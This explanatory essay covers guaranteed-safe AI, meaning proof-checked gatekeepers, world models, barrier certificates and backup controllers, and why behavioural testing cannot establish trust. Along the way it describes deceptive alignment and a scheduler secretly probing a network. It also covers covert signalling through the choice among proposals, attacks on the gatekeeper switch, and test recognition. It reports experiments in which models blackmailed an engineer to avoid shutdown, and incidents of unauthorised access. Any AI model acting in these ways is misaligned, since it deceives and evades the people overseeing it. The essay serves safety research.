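# Guaranteed-safe AI as a bet that safety can be specified when AI behaviour cannot be trusted

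## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes and how alignment difficulty is ranked

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs for using powerful AI systems without trusting them. An AI's output takes effect only after a separate program has checked a mathematical argument that the output is safe. The designs rest on the bet that people can write down precisely what safety means for a given task and how the relevant part of the world works, even if nobody can be confident that an advanced AI will behave well.

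Suppose the operator of an electricity grid wants a very capable AI to decide how much each power station generates, so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. Nobody understands the AI well, and it may have faults that no test has found or pursue some aim other than a stable grid. Instead of connecting the AI to the controls, the operator has it send its proposed settings to a small program, along with a proof that they keep every power line below its limit and the grid's frequency within its permitted band. The program checks the proof step by step and lets the settings through only if every step holds. Otherwise, the grid stays on its existing controls and the AI has to try again.

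This arrangement doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, but it relies heavily on the people who set it up. The proof is about a mathematical description of the grid, so if that description omits a failing transformer, the grid can go down even when the proof is correct. The checking program also accepts anything that meets the written standard, so if the engineers forgot to mention hospitals, settings that black out a hospital will pass. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call the description of the surroundings a world model, the written standard a safety specification and the checking program a verifier. A design counts as guaranteed-safe AI if the three together yield a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that no violation can occur or an upper limit on the chance of one.

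### Why a proof can stand in for trust

A formal proof is a chain of statements in which each one follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Proofs in mathematics journals skip steps that an expert can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians write formal proofs with proof assistants, programs such as Lean that reject any step the rules do not allow. Lean's users had built up more than 100,000 machine-checked theorems by 2023, according to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023).

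Formal verification applies the same method to things that engineers build. The engineer describes a program or device mathematically, states a property it should have, and proves that the property holds in every case the description allows. Testing cannot do this, because even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs (around 340 trillion trillion trillion), far too many to test. Tegmark and Omohundro date the idea of proving an algorithm correct to Alan Turing's work in 1936 and the field of formal methods to the 1980s, and by 2000 chip designers routinely ran automatic provers on their designs.

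Proofs are useful for AI safety because they are much harder to find than to check. Finding one may take enormous ingenuity, but a checker can be a few hundred lines of code, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, which is short enough for people to read and understand in full. It therefore doesn't matter who found the proof, since no AI, however intelligent or hostile, can construct a valid proof of a false statement. But an AI can still look for outputs that satisfy the written standard and do damage anyway, and a more capable AI will be better at finding them.

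### Alignment and the ten levels

None of this would be necessary if developers could reliably achieve alignment, which means building AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers don't write aims directly into a modern AI. They train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, then judge from its behaviour what it has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues separate two ways for this to go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, because what they can define and measure differs from what they mean. The AI may also learn some other aim that happened to earn the same reward in training, even if developers rewarded the right thing. The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well under observation in order to pursue other aims later, so its test record would look just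 like that of a trustworthy system.

How hard alignment will be is one of the main disagreements in the field. In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew the possibilities as a spectrum from trivial to impossible, with building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science in between. Researchers still use this scale. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025 by Olah's colleague Evan Hubinger, argued that it was still very possible that alignment would be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that there was little evidence to rule this out.

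Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (July 2023) turned the spectrum into a ten-level scale. The scale concerns transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society. Martin defines difficulty as the complexity and effort involved in aligning such a system's behaviour, objectives and decisions with human values well enough to deal with the risks from unaligned AI. Each level is named after the technique that would be enough to achieve this.

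| Level | Sufficient technique | What the level supposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment by default | Without special training, AIs do the commonsense version of what people ask |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on people's ratings of the AI's behaviour works if developers do it diligently |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human ratings are too sparse, and AI-generated feedback must cover the unusual cases |
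| 4 | Scalable oversight | People need AI help to supervise work they could not judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | AIs aligned by the earlier methods must help to invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Overseers must inspect the AI's internal processes, because behaviour can hide deception completely |
| 7 | Experiments with potentially catastrophic systems | AIs defeat even internal inspection, but researchers can still contain and study them |
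| 8 | Theoretical research | Failures come too fast or too late for experiments, so understanding must come first |
| 9 | A fundamentally new paradigm | No system built on deep learning can be aligned |
| 10 | None | Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

Placing alignment at level 4 therefore means claiming that scalable oversight would work and constitutional AI would not. The first of Martin's two thresholds comes after level 3, when behavioural safety becomes insufficient. Martin follows the researcher Ajeya Cotra in arguing that an AI which understands its own situation and earns perfect marks from human judges has probably learned to predict what the judges will approve of, instead of learning the goal they had in mind.

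The label slightly overstates the table beneath it. Better-than-human scrutiny of behaviour still works at levels 4 and 5, but from level 6 onwards it fails, however good it is. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up article from September 2024, gives a hypothetical example from each side of that line. In the first, an assistant asked about a new economic policy gives the answer its overseer would like to hear, because nobody can check the forecast yet. A sharper overseer could catch this. In the second, a factory scheduler produces excellent schedules while secretly studying the factory's network for weaknesses. It turns down every small opportunity to misbehave because it is waiting for a large one, and no examination of its schedules would reveal the plan.

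The second threshold comes after level 7. Beyond it, Martin follows Nate Soares in assuming a sharp left turn, a sudden gain in an AI's generality and capability that makes earlier alignment methods useless. Developers can still use each generation of AI to oversee the next if capabilities rise quickly but continuously, but not after a sharp left turn, when lessons learned from weaker systems no longer carry over.

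The scale ranks levels without measuring the distance between them, so level 8 is not twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects especially big jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The ranking also doesn't measure how much work each technique will take to develop. Interpretability ranks above scalable oversight because Martin expects it to catch failures that oversight alone would miss, but it could still be the easier research problem. The required level may rise as AI improves. Martin thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, needed something between levels 2 and 3, and that a modest successor might need 5.

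The phrase "well enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a technique must work on AI of any power, or only that it must align a system capable of reducing the overall danger, for instance by strengthening cyberdefence or doing safety research. The second, looser reading is the relevant one for guaranteed-safe AI, which began as a stopgap. Martin's table has no separate level for formal verification.

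### Where the proposals came from

Dalrymple and colleagues count research agendas from as early as 2020 as members of the family. A later one, the Open Agency Architecture, took its name and many of its broad ideas from Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as one agent that makes secret plans and carries them out, since people do not build factories or develop drugs that way. In an "open agency", some AI models would draft many plans, most of which nobody would use, other models would criticise the drafts, and others would carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. People would direct the whole process. Drexler offered no proofs. He meant the separation of roles to make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less harmful.

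David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, added the mathematics. In December 2022, two months before Drexler's own write-up, his *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed that AI systems help people build a formal model of the world and state their requirements in the model's language. Other AI systems would then search for a plan, and a verified program would check the plan against the model and the requirements. In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread. It called building the world model one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He aimed to get humanity through the period of acute danger from AI and leave the question of what AI should ultimately value for later.

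Davidad set out the hypotheses on which the plan depended and argued that if any of them failed, the failure would show before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is persuasive for the search for proofs, since the plan would not be deployed if the search failed. It is much less persuasive for the specification. If everyone forgets to include a requirement, a proof can still succeed, and the first sign of the omission may be the harm it causes.

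In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building proof requirements into hardware, so that powerful chips would not run any program without a proof of compliance. They expected that most of the programs that finally ran would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks looked too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover the methods and turn them into conventional code that carried its own proof, work that people can do only slowly and with enormous effort.

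These lines of work came together at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell credit the meeting with showing them how similar their agendas were. The joint paper, with seventeen authors, followed in May 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the family of approaches its present name but did not claim that its three-part structure was new, tracing it as far back as a 1961 problem-solving program. They also took no position on how developers should build the AI. It could be entirely opaque, as long as the verifier could establish that its outputs met the specification.

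By then Britain's public funder of high-risk research, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had made Dalrymple director of a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA put £59 million into the programme, which aimed to match the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would let AI systems act only within proven limits, and lists balancing the electricity grid among the possible first demonstrations. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. The programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), keeps the grid as an example but shifts the main effort towards verification tools and cybersecurity.

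### The five premises

The bet depends on five assumptions. If the first is false, guaranteed-safe AI is unnecessary. If any of the others is false, it fails or makes little difference.

1. Good behaviour in training and tests does not show that an advanced AI will behave well afterwards. Dalrymple's original plan took this for granted: Kolly and Segerie list among its assumptions that training on human feedback will not suffice and that nobody will manage to reverse-engineer an arbitrary model. If behaviour were good evidence, the grid operator could test the AI thoroughly and connect it.

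2. People can state safety formally. This does not require a theory of everything that humans value. Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's example of a concert: keeping the sound below 80 decibels protects the audience's hearing, and the person who sets the limit need know nothing about music. Grids have limits of this kind. It is less clear that an AI which gives medical or political advice has any.

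3. People can model the relevant part of the world well enough for a proof about the model to hold in reality. The model may be coarse, and it may allow for things that never happen. It must not leave out anything that does happen and bears on safety.

4. AI can find the proofs in time. Davidad made the timing part of the hypothesis: the method has to become practical soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to gain by switching to it. A proof technique that arrives after others have deployed equally powerful AI without one would protect very little.

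5. The organisations that build and run AI will adopt the method. Unchecked AI will usually be cheaper and quicker to deploy, and Dalrymple set the programme the task of answering the objection that the economy would simply use mainstream AI instead. The planned answer was a working system, in real use at a real organisation.

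## How a world model, a specification and a verifier produce a guarantee

Definition 3.1 in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues requires that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together yield a quantitative guarantee. The definition also allows several world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. For instance, a grid operator who can't tell whether a transformer is sound can keep one model in which it works and another in which it fails, and demand a proof that covers both.

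A "quantitative" guarantee includes a number, even if that number is zero. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, compared this with the history of bridges. In the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Civil engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in the next ten years, as long as nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. That condition matters as much as the number, and a guarantee about an AI system also depends on conditions, which are everything that the world model assumes.

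### One action on its way to the grid

Suppose the AI proposes generator settings for the next hour. The world model gives the range of outcomes those settings could lead to, allowing for changes in demand, the weather and equipment faults. It has to do this for any settings the AI might propose, including ones nobody has tried, so a record of the grid's past behaviour is not enough.

Engineers write the safety specification, here the limits on line temperature and frequency, in terms of the world model's variables. If the model has no variable for line temperature, no specification can limit it.

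The verifier then checks the AI's proof that the chance of an unacceptable outcome during the hour is below some threshold. People have to choose this threshold separately. A one-in-a-thousand risk might be acceptable for a warehouse robot but far too high for a national grid. Ammann thinks an advantage of the approach is that a society could argue openly about both the specification and the threshold, instead of leaving a research team to decide that its system seems safe enough.

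If the proof passes, the settings take effect, but only for the hour it covers. The AI has to get its next proposal verified before the hour ends, or the grid goes back to its existing controls. A shorter period makes each proof easier, since less can go wrong in it, but leaves less time to find the next one.

The operator could instead have the verifier check a whole policy in advance, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. This suits equipment that must react in milliseconds, but the verifier then has to analyse the policy itself, which may be a neural network. To address this, Dalrymple proposed in 2024 to adapt powerful AI models into networks that are easier to verify.

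AI may also help to build the world model and the specification, but it needs much closer supervision for this work. The verifier checks proposals against the world model, so an error in the model can let a bad proposal through. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes using narrow AI systems to assist human modellers and keeping the finished models in a form that people can audit.

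### The three ladders

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each on a scale. The scale for world models has six levels. In the table, a causal model describes which things in the world affect which others.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; assumptions about the world stay buried in the AI's training data and design |
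| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No model needed, because the guarantee covers every possible world |

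The specification ladder runs from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, where the specification captures everything that people might want in every context. Higher levels make the standard more explicit and cover more of what people care about. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, and a grid operator does not need one.

The verifier ladder has the most levels, numbered 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing. The higher levels are methods that rely on proof, which Ammann divides into three kinds.

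An estimate that converges (levels 6 and 7) comes with a proof that it would approach a correct bound on the risk if the computer ran for long enough. The proof doesn't show how close the estimate is at any given time. A program might put the risk of a blackout at only 1% because it hasn't yet examined a whole class of causes. More computation makes the estimate more trustworthy, but the operator can't be sure at any particular moment that it is high enough. Bengio proposes a method of this kind in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

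A sound bound (levels 8 and 9) is a number that the true risk provably does not exceed, given the world model. If the bound on the chance that a line overheats today is 1%, the real figure may be a tenth of that, but it can't be 2%. A yes-or-no proof is stronger because its conclusion involves no probability. Ammann's example is a proof that two subsystems will never operate at the same time.

An unstated world model fails Definition 3.1, as does level 0 on the specification or verifier ladder. Even thorough testing fails it, because testing establishes nothing definite about untested cases. Verifiers therefore count as guaranteed safe only from about level 6, and strong guarantees need levels 8 to 10, where the result is valid as soon as the proof is complete. A high level on one ladder doesn't make up for a low one on another. For example, a level 1 world model is a simulator built from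 an unreadable neural network, so even a flawless proof about it establishes only what the network predicts.

The main proposals aim at different levels of the ladders. Tegmark and Omohundro want formal proofs that reach down to hardware and physical law, which puts them near the top for both world models and verifiers. Bengio's proposal relies on estimates that converge and on a trained network that generates many candidate theories, as at level 2 of the world-model ladder. Dalrymple wanted world models audited by teams of people (level 3) and put the programme's machine-learning work at verifier levels 7 to 9. Stuart Russell has long argued that an AI should remain uncertain about what people want. Definition 3.1 accommodates this by allowing a distribution over specifications, though Russell's idea doesn't by itself determine a level of proof.

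### A certificate worked through

A single well-chosen function can establish a sound bound, one that covers every way in which events might unfold. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, showed how such a function, called a barrier certificate, can rule out unsafe behaviour or put an upper limit on its probability. Their method does not require computing the full set of states that the system might reach. For systems with an element of chance, Anand, Murali and colleagues define the certificate as a non-negative function of the system's state that decreases in expectation as the system evolves. For safety alone, it is enough that the function never rises in expectation.

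For example, a power line might be at 80°C and become unsafe at 100°C. Each minute, under the AI's proposed settings, its temperature would rise by 10°C with probability 1/11 or fall by 10°C with probability 10/11. Along with the settings, the AI submits a function V that assigns a number to each temperature. V is 1 at 100°C and is divided by 10 for every 10°C below that, so it is 0.1 at 90°C, 0.01 at 80°C and 0.001 at 70°C.

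The verifier has three things to check. V must never be negative and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, which it is. It must start at 0.01, which it does, because the line starts at 80°C. And it must never rise in expectation from one minute to the next. At 90°C there is a 1/11 chance that V goes up to 1 and a 10/11 chance that it drops to 0.01:

(1/11 × 1) + (10/11 × 0.01) = 0.1

This is the value that V already had. The same sum works at every other temperature, because a rise always multiplies V by ten and a fall always divides it by ten.

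The chance of the line ever reaching 100°C is therefore at most 1%. To see why, imagine 10,000 identical lines, all starting at 80°C, so that their values of V add up to 100. If we freeze each line when it reaches 100°C, it keeps a value of 1. Since V never rises in expectation, the expected total stays at or below 100 however long the lines run. Each frozen line contributes 1 to that total and no line has a negative value, so the expected number of frozen lines can't exceed 100 out of 10,000.

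In symbols, let T be the first moment at which the system is unsafe, and let Vₙ be the value of V after n steps, frozen from T onwards. Then

P(T ≤ n) ≤ E[Vₙ] ≤ V₀ = 0.01.

The first inequality holds because Vₙ is at least 1 whenever the system has become unsafe and at least 0 otherwise. The second holds because the expected value of Vₙ never rises. The bound is the same for every n, so it applies however long the system runs. The same argument works for any system with a function that passes the three checks.

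The 1% figure is exact for this line, but in most systems a certificate overstates the risk. The engineers also don't need to know the exact chance of a rise. If they know only that it is at most 1/11, V still passes, because a smaller chance only lowers its average. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the idea to systems in which some events are random and others are picked at every step by an adversary trying to cause harm. The certificate then has to hold against the adversary's worst choice. But if the engineers believe the limit is 1/11 and the true chance of a rise is 1/5, the real risk is just over 6%, and a checker would find no mistake in the proof.

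The example unrealistically allows the line to go on cooling for ever. If it instead stops cooling at the temperature of the surrounding air, 20°C, and stays there until the next rise, it has endless chances to heat up again and, given unlimited time, is practically certain to reach 100°C. The verifier would detect the problem at 20°C, where V is one hundred-millionth and rises slightly in expectation. The remedy is a guarantee with a time limit. The chance of reaching 100°C within n steps is at most the starting value of V plus n times the largest expected rise in V in a single step. For a million minutes, which is nearly two years, this limit is about 1.8%.

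The verifier checked V with one short sum for each temperature and never had to trace a whole day's events. Finding V is harder, because it requires some idea of how dangerous each state is in the long run. The tightest possible V is the probability of eventual disaster from each state, which is what the operator wanted to know. A student could find a V for a line with eight safe temperatures, but writing one by hand for a grid with thousands of interacting parts is hopeless.

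Researchers therefore train neural networks to act as V. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which a program proposes a certificate, a checker searches for a state where the certificate breaks one of the rules, and that counterexample goes into the next round of training. The loop ends when the checker can show that no counterexample exists, so nobody has to trust the network that serves as V. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses the harder task of training the controller and its certificate together, so that the controller can change if no certificate can be found for it.

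Ammann's 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme makes this division of labour central, with AI doing the search and a small trusted checker verifying what it finds. Checking takes less computation than searching, but it can still take a lot. When temperatures and voltages vary continuously, a checker can't examine every state individually and may have to divide the states into small boxes and prove that the rules hold throughout each one. Dividing each of ten variables into a hundred intervals produces 10²⁰ boxes.

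An operator could also satisfy a certificate that covers only safety by switching off the grid, which keeps every line cool. *Reach-avoid* certificates therefore require the system to reach a goal as well as avoid danger. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), V has to keep falling on average until the system reaches its target. To guarantee success with probability p, V must also be at least 1/(1−p) times as large in the unsafe states as it is at the start. For a 99% guarantee that factor is 100, the same as the rise from 0.01 to 1 in the power line example.

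### Monitors and backup controllers

The guarantee depends on the world model being right, so most versions of the design add protection in case it is wrong. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. According to the model above, a line has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of warming in six minutes out of ten. If a cool line does so, the model is probably wrong, and the operator still has some time to hand control to a simpler, more cautious system. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose model could use a monitor. Its simulator represents the contact between ball and soft rubber with three imaginary springs. That is accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has proved how large the simulator's errors can be.

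A monitor is useful only if the discrepancy appears before the harm. It would detect a line that heats too often, but might miss a flaw that stays invisible until failure.

The handover also has to come early enough, which control engineers arrange with an established design called the simplex architecture. It pairs a powerful but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup, and a decision module switches between them. *S3A* (2012) sums up the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". By then, engineers had already applied it to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

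*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Some admissible states aren't recoverable. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup while the system is still recoverable, which can be well before it breaks any limit.

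Suppose the power line's backup disconnects some customers, which always cools the line at once. Then 90°C is recoverable. The AI can keep control at 80°C, since the worst it can do in a minute is heat the line to 90°C, where the backup takes over. The chance of reaching 100°C was 1% with the AI alone and is now zero, as long as the line can't heat by more than ten degrees a minute and the backup works as described. If the backup needed a minute to take effect, 90°C would no longer be recoverable and the backup would have to take over at 80°C.

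The more cautious this early switching is, the more it rules out situations in which the AI could have done better than the backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick switching rules based on barrier certificates need very little computation, but become conservative when the certificates are restrictive. If the backup constantly takes over, the operator has an expensive AI but gets roughly the same performance as before.

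The original architecture also needs a proof, made in advance, that the backup is safe, and for many good controllers no such proof exists. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace it. The system always stores a sequence of backup commands that has already passed a check. Before the AI's next command takes effect, the decision module checks that a safe backup sequence would still be available afterwards. If so, the AI's command goes ahead and the new sequence replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the system carries out the stored sequence, so neither controller has to be reliable. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, even though the networks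 sometimes issued unsafe commands.

A backup controller is attractive for guaranteed-safe AI because it reduces long-range safety to a series of short checks. Critics had objected that proofs about complex systems would cover only brief periods. Ammann replies that this is enough, because the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead to confirm that the backup could still take over. This seems right for grids and aircraft, where a safe state exists and the system can get back to it. It doesn't carry over to irreversible actions, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous pathogen, because no backup controller could then restore a safe state.

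Another difficulty is that a hostile AI might attack the switch instead of the grid. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protected only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* moved both onto a separate chip to guard against malware such as Stuxnet, which had reprogrammed industrial controllers. An operator who takes deceptive alignment seriously would need at least that much separation between the AI and the gatekeeper.

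### Why it does not matter how the AI was trained

The verifier needs only the proposed settings, the certificate, the world model and the specification, so it can reach a verdict without information about who built the AI, what data it was trained on or what it is trying to achieve. If an honest AI and a deceptive one submit the same settings with the same certificate, they should get the same verdict, and they do, because the settings will have the same effect on the grid. The operator therefore doesn't have to find out whether the AI is aligned.

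Training still affects how useful the system is. If an AI has never learned to write certificates, it may propose excellent settings and the verifier may reject every one. One way round this is for developers to extract part of what a network has learned and rewrite it as formally verified code, so that they verify the code instead of the AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, includes this "verifiable program synthesis" among the routes to guaranteed safety. It compares the AI to a physicist who could program a rocket-steering method they had discovered, but not how they recognise their mother's face. Some of the AI's abilities would be lost in the same way, which the agenda counts as a form of capability reduction.

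The AI's aims can also matter when many proposals would pass, because the AI chooses among them. Suppose 1,024 slightly different settings would all pass the verifier. By picking one, the AI can send ten bits of information to anyone who knows the code. At one proposal every five minutes, that makes 2,880 bits a day, enough for a few sentences of text to an accomplice or another AI.

Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Many different grid settings usually meet the requirements, so the operator would have to add rules that leave only one option, for example by accepting only the cheapest safe settings and fixing in advance how to break ties. Proving that no cheaper settings are safe can be much harder than proving that the proposed settings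 are safe. Ammann accepts that a weaker limit on the AI's freedom of choice may sometimes be necessary.

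## Whether an AI's behaviour can be trusted after testing

The first premise of guaranteed-safe AI is that the grid operator would be reckless to connect the AI to the controls just because it had done well in a long series of tests. Tests cover only a sample of the situations an AI will meet. Once deployed, it will face new ones, including some in which it could do far more damage than any test allows. A capable AI may also be able to tell whether it is being tested. More testing can make up for a small sample, but not for an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

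### What a clean record establishes

Suppose the AI makes a dangerous proposal with a fixed probability p each time, independently of what happened before. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 300 trials without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At one proposal every five minutes, that would take more than 28 years.

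The AI would make about 105,000 proposals a year, so with a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one dangerous proposal in a year would be about 10%. Showing that the chance is no more than 1% over a decade would take more than 300 million trials without a failure. If a trial fails, the developers will probably retrain the AI to fix the problem, and the trials will have to start again because the retrained AI is a different system.

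Simulations can run much faster than a real grid, and developers of popular AI models can quickly collect millions of ordinary conversations. The bigger obstacle is that the formula also assumes the trials are a fair sample of what the AI will face later. If no trial included a cyberattack during a heatwave, the clean record puts no limit on how often the AI would fail in one.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI that went rogue could succeed. Developers can train and test for good behaviour on safe inputs, but they need it to carry over to the dangerous ones. They could test this directly only by giving the AI a real opportunity to go rogue, and an AI that failed the test could cause the catastrophe they were trying to avoid.

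An AI that recognises tests weakens the bound further. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but in the rest it fails as often as it would in deployment. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)p, so a clean record shows only that

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

If the AI recognises 99% of its tests, three million clean trials give a bound on its failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises all of them, no amount of testing gives a bound. The operator doesn't know what fraction of the tests the AI recognises and can't work it out from the clean record.

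The same problem arises for an operator who starts with a rough opinion instead of a formula. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is deceptive. If a deceptive AI would pass every test, just as an honest one would, the chance is still 10% after a perfect record. If a deceptive AI would have had a 50% chance of failing at least one test, a perfect record lowers the figure to about 5%. Tests are informative only to the extent that a deceptive AI would do worse on them.

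### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 found

Current models recognise some tests, and this can affect their scores. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's misalignment score was 0%. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was running, the score rose to 8%, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If the original score had come from a thousand clean trials, the formula above would have put the failure rate below 0.3%. The 8% may not be the true rate either, because interfering with a model's internal activity can change more than its awareness of tests.

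The best evidence on the other side concerns whether good behaviour spreads beyond the situations used in training. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before the dilemmas were published and so could not have included them.

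In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests reduced that rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

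The researchers then tried training the model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The AI in these conversations explained how the user might handle, for example, an opportunity to reach a reasonable goal by getting round some form of oversight, but it faced no temptation and took no actions itself. This training achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did best on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

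In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not aimed at blackmail. In a separate run on a Haiku-class model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

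These results are evidence against the claim that training can only teach an AI to pass the tests it was trained on. Good behaviour spread from conversations to a setting where the AI used tools and acted on its own. But that setting was still a test, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the untrained models treated it as the opening of a dramatic story. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude.

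They also found that a good test score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Anthropic's related project, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, used AI agents to find fixes for ten alignment failures, but did not check whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks.

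Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' earlier finding that some training generalized widely and some hardly at all. Developers lack a reliable way to predict which will happen, and Lindsey wants interpretability research to help them anticipate how training will affect alignment.

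Models have also misbehaved on real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity evaluations. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so testing had found them, but nobody had managed to fix them. Oversight is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026)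 found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" and thought that the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection might be preferable to a typical person's. Hubinger was still very worried about future models.

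### Dalrymple's change of mind

David Dalrymple's original plan took the first premise for granted, but by early 2026 he thought current language models were probably already on course to become good. He explained why in two online conversations, tutor vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* and davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue*. The interviewer in the first, who writes as tutor vals, is on the board of the French Centre for AI Safety. Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple's opponent in the second, runs projects that aim to slow AI progress.

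Dalrymple said that the models were "in the right basin", meaning a valley in which a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls to the same place. The bottom represents what he calls the natural abstraction of Good, an idea of goodness that independent minds would all reach if they reflected for long enough. He thinks that current models are somewhere on the slopes, and that AIs that keep reflecting and improving themselves will probably move towards the bottom. He put the remaining risk at 5 to 8%, which he still considered unacceptable.

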